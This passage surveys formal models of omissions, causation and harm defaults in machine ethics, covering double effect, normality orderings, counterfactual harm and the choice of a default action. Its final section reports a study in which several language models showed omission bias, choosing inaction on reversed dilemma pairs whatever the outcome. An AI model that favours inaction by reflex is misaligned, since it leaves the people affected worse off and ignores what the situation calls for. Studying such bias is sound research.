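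In a follow-up study, *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected a large set of judgements online, using dilemmas that each offered a choice between action and inaction. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the answers fitted double effect regardless of the participants' backgrounds or the order of the questions. All three researchers who ran the 2006 experiment also worked on this one, so it is not an independent replication. It also focused on double effect, so the 2006 pairs remain the more direct evidence about omissions.

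Both studies were about human agents. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle and colleagues put either a human or a robot in a trolley-like case and compared people's moral judgements when the agent acted and when it did not. Bonnemains and colleagues report that the judgements depended on whether the agent was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot.

None of the encodings in the opening table has a variable for the kind of agent, so each produces the same verdict for a robot as for a human bystander. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that if people expect different decisions from robots, existing moral theories may not be the right ones to implement. Similarly, a modeller who set λ from ratings of people like Evan and Jeff would need separate evidence before using that value in a robot.

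## Which omissions count as causes of harm

A program that counts the deaths an agent allows must also determine which agents allowed them. Suppose a homeowner goes away and pays a gardener to water the plants. The gardener never waters them, neither does a stranger who walks past the open gate every day, and the plants die. They would have lived if either person had watered them. By a but-for test, both omissions caused the plants' deaths, and so did the omission of everyone else who could have watered them.

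Most people would say that only the gardener's omission caused the deaths. *Cause by Omission and Norm* calls the difficulty of explaining why people count some omissions as causes but not others the *selection problem*.

### Too many causes or none

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, presents the problem as a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or they cause far more than common sense allows. In McGrath's example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. Barry's promise distinguishes him from Carlos, but it is hard to see how a promise could affect whether an omission caused the plant's death.

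David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett accept that omissions like Carlos's are causes, and suggest that we leave them unmentioned because they are seldom relevant. McGrath replies that Alice would sincerely deny that Carlos caused the plant's death, rather than just fail to mention him. Reminding her that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it would only make her doubt the but-for test.

Helen Beebee holds that no omission is a cause. On her view, omissions help to explain events, and people confuse explaining with causing. McGrath objects that Carlos's failure to water explains the death in the same way as Barry's. If people were simply confusing explaining with causing, they should call Carlos a cause as well.

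Replacing an omission with whatever the person did instead would not help a modeller choose between the gardener and the stranger, because the stranger was also doing something else. *Metaphysics of Omissions* describes Jonathan Schaffer's view that a gardener's failure to water a plant just is the painting of a fence, "described negatively", and objects that no single event is the obvious replacement for an omission.

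The 2018 model of Berreby and colleagues faces the selection problem because it creates one omission for each available action. They accept that "very many omissions occur" whenever someone fails to act. Suppose that watering ends the fluent "the soil is dry", and that an automatic event kills the plants if the soil is still dry in the afternoon. Anyone's omission to water then starts "the soil is dry" and so causes the deaths. The modeller can exclude Carlos by making presence in the garden a precondition of watering, but this does not exclude the stranger at the gate, who could walk in. In Olson's logic, the modeller writes each causal law by hand and so could write one for the gardener and none for the stranger, which would give the expected answer without explaining it.

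### The four counterfactual tests

Berreby and colleagues call their basic causal relations "blind" because they don't account for what else could have happened. They therefore add four tests for cases where an action or omission φ has led to an outcome ψ. In the first, *counterfactual validity*, they reverse φ, keep the other actions the same where that is still possible, and check whether ψ still occurs.

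The other three cover every way events could have continued from the moment of the choice. Let Σ(φ) be the set of continuations that contain φ, Σ(¬φ) the set of those that don't, and Ψ the set of those in which ψ occurs at some point.

$$\text{Cruciality:}\quad \Sigma(\neg\varphi)\cap\Psi=\varnothing$$

$$\text{Extrinsic necessity:}\quad \Sigma(\neg\varphi)\subseteq\Psi$$

$$\text{Elicited necessity:}\quad \Sigma(\varphi)\subseteq\Psi$$

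An omission is crucial if the outcome could not have occurred without it. The outcome is extrinsically necessary if it would have occurred without the omission whatever anyone did, as when a car hits a jaywalker whom the next car would certainly have hit. It has elicited necessity if nobody could prevent it after φ, as when a cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen to turn it off. Berreby and colleagues suggest that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility and that the other three properties tend to increase it.

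To apply the tests to the garden, assume that one watering saves the plants. (We also have to set aside the fault in the 2018 rules that lets one person's omission cancel another person's action.)

| Test | Gardener's omission | Stranger's omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactually valid | Yes | Yes |
| Crucial | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome extrinsically necessary | No | No |
| Makes the outcome necessary, if both have their only chance at the same time | No | No |
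| Makes the outcome necessary, if the stranger passes after the gardener has gone | No | Yes |

The two omissions differ only in the last row, and that difference is the reverse of what it should be. The gardener's omission doesn't make the plants' deaths unavoidable, because the stranger can still save them after the gardener goes home. Once the stranger walks on, nobody can save them, so the stranger's omission does make their deaths unavoidable.

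Cruciality also gives odd results for omissions. Berreby and colleagues give the example of someone who starts using drugs when any one of several relatives could have noticed and stopped it. They call this a case without cruciality and suggest that the relatives might share the blame. But if φ is one relative's failure to step in and ψ is the continued drug use, their formal definition makes φ crucial, because the drug use would have stopped if that relative had acted. The same is true of every other relative's failure. The definition fits the example only if φ is a successful intervention, which another relative could have made instead.

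The tests are still useful for grading responsibility, which is their main purpose. But because they depend only on what people could have done and what would have followed, the gardener's contract does not affect their results.

### Filtering by what is normal

Lawyers have long separated causes from background conditions by asking what is normal. *Causality and Rights* uses two fires to illustrate this distinction, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew in 1959. Oxygen is only a background condition of a fire in a cinema, because cinemas always contain oxygen. But if oxygen leaks into a part of a laboratory that is normally kept free of it and a fire follows, the oxygen is a cause.

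McGrath applies a similar idea to omissions. *Absence and Abnormality* restates her later proposal, from 2005, as two conditions. An absence causes an effect if and only if:

1. the effect depends counterfactually on the absence, and
2. the corresponding presence is a normal preventer of the effect.

A gardener's watering, unlike a passing stranger's, is a normal way for these plants to survive. The paper itself compares its author with Jeff Bezos, neither of whom waters the author's plants. Only the author's omission counts as a cause of harm, because a standard of care for one's own property determines what is normal.

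In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) build normality into structural causal models and apply it to causes of every kind. They add a normality ordering of *worlds*, where a world gives a value to every variable in the model. The expression *s* ⪰ *s*′ means that *s* is at least as normal as *s*′. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable.

They start from the definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which adds to the but-for test the option of holding other variables fixed. Their new condition restricts which comparison worlds may count:

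$$s(u;\ X=x',\ W=w)\ \succeq\ s(u)$$

The right side represents the actual world, given background conditions *u*. The left side represents the comparison world, in which the candidate cause *X* has a different value, *x*′, and the variables *W* have the values *w*. The comparison world must be at least as normal as the actual one.

Let *G* be 1 if the gardener waters the plants, *R* be 1 if the stranger does, and *D* be 1 if the plants die:

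$$D=(1-G)(1-R)$$

In the actual world, (*G*, *R*, *D*) = (0, 0, 1). Suppose gardeners typically water plants and strangers typically do not. Changing *G* gives the world (1, 0, 0), which is more normal than the actual one, so the gardener's omission is a cause. Changing *R* gives (0, 1, 0), in which the stranger acts atypically. This world is either less normal than the actual one or, if we also count living plants as typical, incomparable with it. The condition fails either way, so the stranger's omission is not a cause.

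Other normality orderings change which omissions count as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who doesn't water a holidaymaker's flowers, and report that Beebee and Michael Moore count the weather, but not the neighbour, as a cause of the flowers' death. An ordering gives that result if it treats both the drought and a helpful neighbour as atypical. If every world is equally normal, the normality condition excludes nothing, and everyone who could have helped is a cause again. Halpern and Hitchcock intend this flexibility because they want to represent the disagreement about omissions. They leave it to philosophers and psychologists to decide which ordering is right.

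### Self-contained networks

Christopher Hitchcock had earlier used defaults in a different way, which Colombo considers the most promising account of how people distinguish doing from allowing. Hitchcock's account gives each variable a default value. The network connecting an agent's choice to an outcome consists of the choice, the outcome, and every variable on a path between them. The network is *self-contained* if every variable after the choice takes its default value whenever the variables that feed into it from inside the network take theirs and everything outside the network stays as it actually is.

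Colombo then defines doing and allowing. When an outcome depends on the agent within a network, the agent does it if the network is self-contained and allows it if the network is not.

In the trolley case, let the defaults be that the bystander leaves the switch alone, the train stays on the main track and everyone is alive. When the switch and the train are at their defaults, the person on the side track lives. The network linking the switch to that person's fate is therefore self-contained, so a bystander who throws the switch kills that person. The five on the main track die even when the switch and the train are at their defaults, because the danger to them comes from outside the network. A bystander who leaves the switch alone therefore allows their deaths.

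The result for the gardener depends on the default for *G*. If the default is not watering, the plants die while *G* is at its default, and the gardener allows them to die. If the contract makes watering the default, the network is self-contained and the gardener kills them. The stranger's default is not watering, so the stranger allows them to die in both versions. Making watering the gardener's default therefore matches the intuition that the gardener did something worse. It doesn't solve the selection problem, because the deaths also depend on the stranger and everyone else within reach of the tap, who all count as allowing them.

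### Removed barriers and withdrawn aid

Some conduct looks like both doing and allowing. For example, a doctor switches off a life-support machine, someone removes a barrier that was holding back a danger, or a helper stops helping. The agent may well move their body, but the victim dies of a threat the agent did not create.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that whether removing a protection counts as killing or letting die depends on who provided it and whether it still needed anything from that person. Someone who withdraws their own aid while it still depends on their effort lets the victim die. Someone who removes another person's aid, or their own aid after it has become complete and self-sustaining, kills the victim. On this account, a doctor who unplugs the machine they have been using to treat a patient lets the patient die, while an intruder who unplugs the same machine kills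 the patient.

McGrath's normality condition applies only to absences, so it does not distinguish these two people if we describe both as switching off the machine. If we instead describe the doctor as not continuing treatment, the condition applies, and whether this omission counts as a cause of harm depends on whether continuing would have been normal. McGrath does not need to choose between the two descriptions, because she argues that making an outcome happen and allowing it to happen can overlap.

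Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds by normality can distinguish the doctor from the intruder. If doctors normally switch off the machine when such a patient asks, the world in which this doctor leaves it on is less normal than the actual one, so the doctor is not a cause of the death. The world in which the intruder leaves the machine alone is more normal than the actual world, so the intruder is a cause.

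The four counterfactual tests treat the doctor and the intruder alike. Berreby and colleagues observe that people often judge the assisted suicide of a terminally ill patient less harshly than other killings because the patient would have died anyway. But the patient would also have died anyway in the case where an intruder unplugs the machine. Another problem is that extrinsic necessity requires only that the outcome occur at some point after the choice. If a simulation runs long enough to include death from old age, and the modeller uses the same event for every death, every killing brings about a death that was extrinsically necessary.

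#### A gate on the track

In a version of the trolley case with a barrier, a closed gate across the main track is strong enough to stop the train before it reaches the five people.

If the gate stays shut by itself, "the gate is shut" is an inertial fluent, which stays true until an event, such as someone opening the gate, ends it. The opening is then part of the causal chain that leads to the crash. If the gate has a spring and someone has to hold it shut, the fluent is non-inertial and lapses unless the holder renews it at each step. A holder who stops performs no action. The choice between the two kinds of fluent therefore encodes part of McMahan's account, whether the protection sustains itself, but not who provided the protection.

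Suppose an intruder drags the holder away from the spring gate. In the 2018 model, this "excludes" the next act of holding, because the holder can no longer reach the gate. Berreby and colleagues let only the relation "causes" carry over from one link of a chain to the next, so no causal chain connects the intruder to the crash, even though the intruder surely kills the five.

Self-contained networks have trouble here too. Let *P* be 1 if the intruder drags the holder away, *K* be 1 if the holder keeps the gate shut, and *F* be 1 if the five die:

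$$K=1-P,\qquad F=1-K$$

The defaults for *P* and *F* are 0. If someone gives up voluntarily, we set *K* to 0 directly.

| Default for *K* | The holder gives up | The intruder drags the holder away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not holding | Allowing | Allowing |
| Holding | Doing | Doing |
| McMahan's verdict | Allowing | Doing |

Neither default gives both of McMahan's verdicts. If not holding is the default, *K* has an unusual value when the intruder stays away, so the intruder's network isn't self-contained. If holding is the default, both the intruder's and the holder's networks are self-contained. A modeller can get both verdicts by keeping "holding" as the default for *K* and adding a variable for the holder's willingness to continue, with "unwilling" as its default. But the only apparent reason to choose that pair of defaults is to get the desired answer.

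Colombo thinks that the facts do not always settle whether an agent did or allowed something. Different people can reasonably bring different expectations to a case, and controversial cases are often described in too little detail.

### The circularity objection

Double effect is supposed to derive a moral verdict from facts about causes. If "normal" includes what people have a duty to do, those facts already contain a moral verdict, and the doctrine's conclusion partly restates what the modeller assumed.

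If we combine Halpern and Hitchcock's condition with the utilities from HERA's switch case and, for simplicity, rank worlds only by whether the bystander's conduct is normal, then what refraining causes depends on what bystanders normally do. If they normally leave switches alone, refraining fails the condition and causes nothing. If they normally rescue the larger group, refraining causes five deaths and one survival.

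| Normal conduct for a bystander | Sum for throwing | Sum for refraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the switch alone | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0, from no consequences |
| Throwing the switch | 0, from no consequences | −5 + 1 = −4 |

The first row reproduces HERA's result for its refraining variable, and the number of people on the track again makes no difference to the verdict on the bystander who stands still. The second row counts refraining as a cause of harm but has a worse defect, because throwing the switch no longer causes the death of the person on the side track once throwing it is normal. Likewise, an executioner who carries out lawful sentences would cause no deaths, so double effect would have no harm to assess.

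Only a norm about what the gardener ought to do reliably distinguishes the gardener's omission from the stranger's. Halpern and Hitchcock mention two alternatives that might keep morality out of the model, but neither handles this case well. The first is a statistical norm. If the gardener has neglected the plants for years, not watering them is statistically normal, so the long neglect becomes an excuse. The second takes the default to be how a system develops when nothing disturbs it. In an undisturbed garden nobody waters the plants, so the gardener is no more a cause than the stranger.

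The usual reply is that human causal judgement works this way too. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if they thought it morally wrong or if it broke a policy. *Cause by Omission and Norm* adds experimental evidence that norms guide which omissions people select as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes judgements about particular causes value-laden, but they don't think it makes causal structure subjective. The equations describe what would happen under each intervention, and the ordering doesn't change them. People use judgements about particular causes to assign responsibility after the event, and these judgements may also help them find the right place to intervene.

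Anyone who defends this reply is committed to a theory that matches what ordinary people say. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose note in *Following the FAD* that many theorists in this field accept this constraint. The paper examines Hitchcock's theory and Halpern and Hitchcock's theory by that standard.

The reply seems to explain correctly why people single out the gardener. It is a weaker defence of a program that checks permissibility, because the four conditions of double effect do not include the bystander's duty to rescue, which someone might dispute. Halpern and Hitchcock help by separating the equations from the ordering, so that a critic can accept the equations and challenge the ordering. They expect such challenges, and say that a lawyer who relied on an assignment of defaults would have to argue for it.

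### Keeping omissions out of the causal layer

Sarmiento and colleagues avoid the circularity by excluding norms from causation. They follow the legal scholar Richard Wright, who divides the question of liability into three stages. A court first identifies conduct that might be wrongful, then establishes whether it contributed to the harm, and finally decides which contributions create liability. Wright holds that only the second stage is purely factual, and Sarmiento and colleagues want their causal model to cover only that stage.

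The model formalises Wright's *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In this version, causes must be events that occurred, so the gardener's failure to water, which is not an event, cannot be a cause. The soil was dry at the start and nothing changed that, and the model attributes such facts to placeholder events before the first step. The plants' deaths therefore trace back to the garden's initial state, not to any agent. For the same reason, a bystander who stands still does not cause the deaths of the five.

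Removing a barrier is different, because it makes the fact "the track is blocked" false. Sarmiento and colleagues count an event that makes a fact false as a cause of an outcome if the outcome required that fact to be false. Someone who opens a self-closing gate or unplugs a life-support machine is therefore a cause of the resulting harm, whether or not they provided the protection.

*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) reaches a similar position in the situation calculus, another logic of action. The primary cause of an effect is the executed action that made it true, provided no later action made it false again. Earlier actions that set up the conditions for the primary cause are also causes. An action that nobody executed is not in the sequence of actions being analysed, so it cannot be a cause.

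These models fall on the first side of McGrath's dilemma, so they need another account of why the gardener is to blame. Legal theory offers one. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) asks why the law should treat omissions as causes rather than as a separate ground for holding people responsible for results. A program could take the second approach by leaving the causal model unchanged and adding a rule, open to inspection, that gardeners must water the plants in their care. To connect this rule with double effect, the modeller could count an omission that breaks it as bad in itself, but the omission would then fail the first condition whatever good it did.

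Sarmiento and colleagues treat their exclusion of omissions as provisional. In 2022 they wrote that an agent's failure to prevent an avoidable harm is relevant to ethical evaluation, and they planned to add a relation of prevention and to study the difference between killing and letting die. The successor paper, *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), concerns cases where either of two events would have been enough for the outcome. It identifies these cases by comparing what happened with what would have happened without one event, without the other, and without both.

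The comparison requires events that are *simply omissible*, meaning that the model always allows the same step without that event and with every other event unchanged. Such an omission is used only in the comparison and is never itself a cause. The definition also excludes cases where an agent must turn left if they do not turn right, because removing the right turn requires adding a left one. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest a later version could rank the remaining alternatives and use the best one, and they again leave the treatment of omissions as causes to future work.

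## How the choice of default action changes the verdict

Any test that compares an agent's conduct with an alternative depends on which alternative the modeller picks. HERA's but-for test always uses the null action, but this is clear only from its equations. Two other definitions of harm make the choice explicit. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the agent's action with a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person must fall below for the outcome to count as harm.

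### Default actions and default utilities

Many philosophers hold that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues replace "without it" with "if the agent had taken the default action", written *ā*. If the agent takes action *a* and outcome *y* follows, the harm is (leaving out background conditions):

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}$$

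*U* is the affected person's utility, and *y*\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced. The formula averages the person's loss relative to each such outcome, given what actually happened. The "max" sets the loss to zero for outcomes that would have been no better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, because everyone who dies on it would have died without it. The second harms 10 patients, because half of the 20 it kills would have recovered untreated.

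Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default:

$$\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a]$$

The left side closely resembles the sums that double-effect programs use to assess proportionality, so it can serve as a proportionality test with an adjustable default action.

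Beckers and colleagues attach the default to the outcome instead. An action *x* with outcome *o* harms a person under two conditions:

1. *u*(*o*) < *d*, where *d* is the default utility.
2. For some alternative *x*′, choosing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than a better outcome *o*′.

"Caused" is used in Halpern's sense, so the test may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The harm is *strict* if, with nothing held fixed, *x*′ would have left the person at least as well off as *o*. Any option in the model can serve as *x*′, so this definition needs no default action.

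*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) mixes the two approaches. It cites Beckers and colleagues for its account of harm, but it measures a decision against a baseline decision that turned out to be harmless. It calculates the harm within the agent's internal model of the world.

### Golf clubs and a swerving car

Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so the simple account implies that Alice harmed him, although most people would say she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues set the default action to keeping the clubs, which is what Alice did, so the harm is zero. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

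Beckers and colleagues also use this example, and get the ordinary verdict by setting the default utility to that of having no clubs. If Bob is a professional golfer's caddy and has received a new set every season, they find it plausible to set the default to having clubs, in which case the golfer harms him by giving him none. The versions differ only in the default. They share the same causal equation, in which Bob has clubs if and only if the other person hands them over.

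Their driving example is harder. An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. The system allows its driver 10 seconds to react to an alert, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. He is injured (utility 0.5), but a collision would have injured him much more severely (utility 0). The default utility is 1, the utility of no injury.

Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. The driver would then have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, so steering harmed him. But in reality, the car would have hit the stationary car if it had stayed on course, so the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. The driver replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the modeller believes him and adds "alert the driver" as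 a third option, the harm is strict.

Under the definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, the same disagreement is about which action is the default. If the default is staying on course, steering into the fence benefits the driver by 0.5 and does him no harm. If the default is alerting him, and he is right about his driving, steering into the fence harms him by 0.5.

### The dispute over omissions

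Richens and colleagues object to default utilities with a longer version of the golf example. Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he had a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing about this, keeps her clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice has harmed Bob too, since he would have been safe with her clubs. If the default action is to keep the clubs, Alice harms nobody.

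Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in an expanded version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, accept that Alice harmed Bob. They argue that leaving someone without golf clubs is very different from causing a robbery. They also use "harm" in a morally neutral sense, in which a forest fire can harm people, so Alice can harm Bob without deserving blame.

This example seems convincing largely because Alice does not know about Eve's plan, but double effect concerns harm that the agent foresees. If Alice knew about the plan and still kept every club in the bag, it would be much less obvious that she merely failed to benefit Bob. The neutral sense of "harm" also has a drawback, because if a program required a justification for every such harm, Alice would have to justify keeping her own property.

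A second example from Richens and colleagues is more damaging. A soldier is drowning, and an officer does not attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried. Another shoots him because the officer does not try. The soldier dies either way, but Halpern's definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot. The rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's omission counts as harming the soldier. Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler case with the same structure and concede that this kind of verdict sounds implausible when someone refrains from acting. They set it aside as an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general.

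One objection to measuring harm against a default action is that an agent who takes the default does zero harm by definition. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction. The obvious default is to prescribe the standard drug, so the doctor did no harm, which seems clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the action is harmless only in the trivial sense that it is being compared with itself, and that someone who asks whether the drug was harmful usually means compared with no treatment. On their view, the question "was it harmful?" is incomplete without a comparison, just as "was it effective?" is.

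Beckers and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because it leaves open which defaults are legitimate. The complaint is fair, but they give no general method for choosing a default utility either. Their paper describes an imaging system that is more accurate than human doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved, while the hospital allows comparison only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the system. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default utility, but it does not determine which default is right.

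### Three patients or two

A hospital robot is supplying oxygen to three patients. It could divert the supply to two others, who will otherwise die, but then the three will die. It could also have stayed in its dock, in which case all five would have died.

Three of Mangan's conditions cause no trouble for diverting. Moving an oxygen supply is neutral in itself, the robot's goal is to save the two, and the deaths of the three are not what saves them. The verdict therefore depends on proportionality. To calculate it, we can apply the formula by Richens and colleagues to each patient separately, with 1 for survival and 0 for death, and add up the results. (Beckers and colleagues warn that adding harms across people is not always appropriate.)

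| Conduct | Default: keep supplying the three | Default: stay in the dock | Default: divert to the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep supplying the three | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Divert to the two | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Each cell shows benefit minus harm. If the default is to keep supplying the three, diverting harms three people to save two, so it fails. If the default is to stay in the dock, diverting harms nobody and saves two, so it passes. The patients and the oxygen are the same in both calculations.

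In every column, the score for supplying the three is exactly 1 higher than the score for diverting to the two. Changing the default adds the same amount to every option's score, so a utilitarian who only ranks the options can ignore the default. But the default matters for double effect, which depends on whether each option scores above zero. The traditional duty to look for a less harmful alternative does not help when the dock is the default, because neither supplying the three nor diverting to the two then does any harm.

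The ranking itself can change if harm counts for more than benefit. Richens and colleagues propose that a cautious agent should maximise *U* − *w*·*h*, where *w* is an extra weight on harm. With *w* = 1 and diverting as the default, supplying the three scores 3 − 2 = 1 and diverting scores 2. The robot would let three people die to save two, because the deaths of the two count as harm while the deaths of the three are part of the default outcome.

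Using a default utility changes the number of people harmed. If the default for every patient is to be alive, supplying the three patients already receiving oxygen harms two people, and diverting harms three. Staying in the dock harms all five because each would have lived under some alternative, even though the robot could have saved at most three. If only the three already receiving oxygen can expect to live, supplying them harms nobody.

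On McMahan's account of withdrawn aid, from the previous section, the answer depends on whose aid the oxygen is. If it is the robot's own continuing aid, diverting it lets the three die, which favours the dock as the default. If the robot merely carries the hospital's oxygen, diverting it takes away someone else's aid and kills the three. It is hard to say which description fits a robot that the hospital owns.

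### Candidates for the default

Modellers have at least five ways to choose a default action. They face a similar choice when they use normality to filter causes.

**Inaction** is the easiest default to program, but it fails whenever someone has a duty to act. The clerk who keeps Bob's prepaid clubs does nothing, and so does a doctor who ignores clinical guidelines and leaves a patient untreated, so neither counts as doing harm under this default.

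In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) train a program to choose treatments while limiting harm to individual patients. They define the harm rate as the share of patients in a given state who would do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action, which serves as the default. The program subtracts a multiple of this rate from each action's outcome. The reference can also be a whole policy, so a hospital could compare a new set of rules with its current one.

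They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. In one setting, it reduced the harm rate from 0.27 to 0.08, but the average outcome score also fell, from 6.06 to 5.11. The reference action was one of four groups of drug combinations, not the absence of treatment. Their results table covers different penalties for harm and different assumed correlations between a patient's possible outcomes, but only one reference action, so it doesn't show how much the improvement depends on which reference action is used.

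A previous policy can simply be a bad one. If the hospital used to give oxygen only to patients who could pay, a robot that lets the others die harms nobody by that standard. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a subtler problem, in which the default moves each time the hospital adopts a new treatment. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis:

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
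| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death within a year | 1/6 | | |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | | | 1/6 |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated, so the hospital would have rejected weak antibiotics if it had compared them with no treatment at the start.

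Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which always gives a consistent ranking. They show that this ranking can put the three treatments in any order, depending on the utilities chosen.

Their example works because the switching rule counts people and leaves out how much each person gains or loses. The formula by Richens and colleagues includes these amounts and avoids the problem. Suppose the hospital switches only if the gain in average utility is at least some fixed multiple of the expected harm. The gains from two switches add up, and the harm of going directly from the first treatment to the third is never greater than the sum of the two harms. So if both switches meet this condition, the direct switch does too. The example is therefore a better argument against counting people than against updating the default.

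The default can be set to what usually happens, as Beckers and colleagues do for tipping. An American waiter who receives no tip is harmed, because customers there almost always tip, but a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip is not. A drawback of this default is that it counts past generosity against the giver. A golfer who buys his caddy clubs every year and then stops has harmed the caddy, while a golfer who never bought his caddy anything has not.

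Using **what duty requires** as the default action gives the expected verdicts on the clerk and the negligent doctor, but the wrong one on the doctor whose patient has the allergic reaction, since that doctor did what duty required. This choice is also open to the circularity objection from the previous section.

**What a competent agent would do.** In the tumour case, a competent radiologist might have found the tumour, but a competent hospital manager would have installed the more accurate system. The patient's death counts as harm by the first standard but not by the second. A modeller could avoid this ambiguity by comparing each action with the one that would have turned out best for that patient, but this standard is too strict. With the two treatments described earlier, 20 patients in 100 die on each, and 16 of those 20 would have survived on the other. Both treatments therefore count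 as harming 16 patients in 100, and the standard no longer distinguishes between them.

No default action gives the right verdict in every case. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question, which seems right for a researcher comparing drugs. When a machine decides which actions are permitted, the choice determines who may die, so the modeller should at least publish the default with the verdict and show the verdicts that other defaults would give.

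### Reversing the default trajectory

To test whether a system's verdicts depend on what happens by default, we can write two versions of a case with the same two possible outcomes, switching which one follows if the agent does nothing. We then check whether the system judges each outcome the same way in both versions.

In a reversed version of the trolley case, the switch is already set to the side track, so the train will kill the one person unless the agent diverts it toward the five. The table gives the double-effect verdicts of four encodings from earlier sections.

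| Encoding | Five die, agent does nothing | Five die, agent throws | One dies, agent throws | One dies, agent does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berreby and colleagues, 2017 rules with waiting added | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| HERA, with a variable for refraining | Not applicable | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |
| HERA, with refraining as "not throwing" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
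| Planning model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

In the first two encodings, but not the last two, the verdict on the deaths of the five depends on whether the agent acts. The first two therefore fail this test, but that is not necessarily a fault, because anyone who accepts the doing/allowing distinction believes that some verdicts should depend on this.

### Omission bias in language models

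The reversal test also works on systems with no equations to inspect. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used it on language models in *OMIT the Action* to measure *omission bias*, which they define as choosing inaction in both versions of a case even though the outcomes are reversed.

In one example, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering badly. In the first version, a friend is waiting for the driver's word to euthanise the deer, and the driver must decide whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to euthanise the deer, and the driver must decide whether to stop the friend. A model that ranks euthanasia above letting the deer suffer should answer yes in the first version and no in the second, and a model with the opposite ranking should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it be killed in the second. Answering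 yes both times is called *action bias*.

Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection as pairs. They then asked a model to answer each pair as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept 218 pairs in which at least one persona consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The tested models answered in a single word, without a persona, and saw the two versions of each dilemma separately.

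| Model | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

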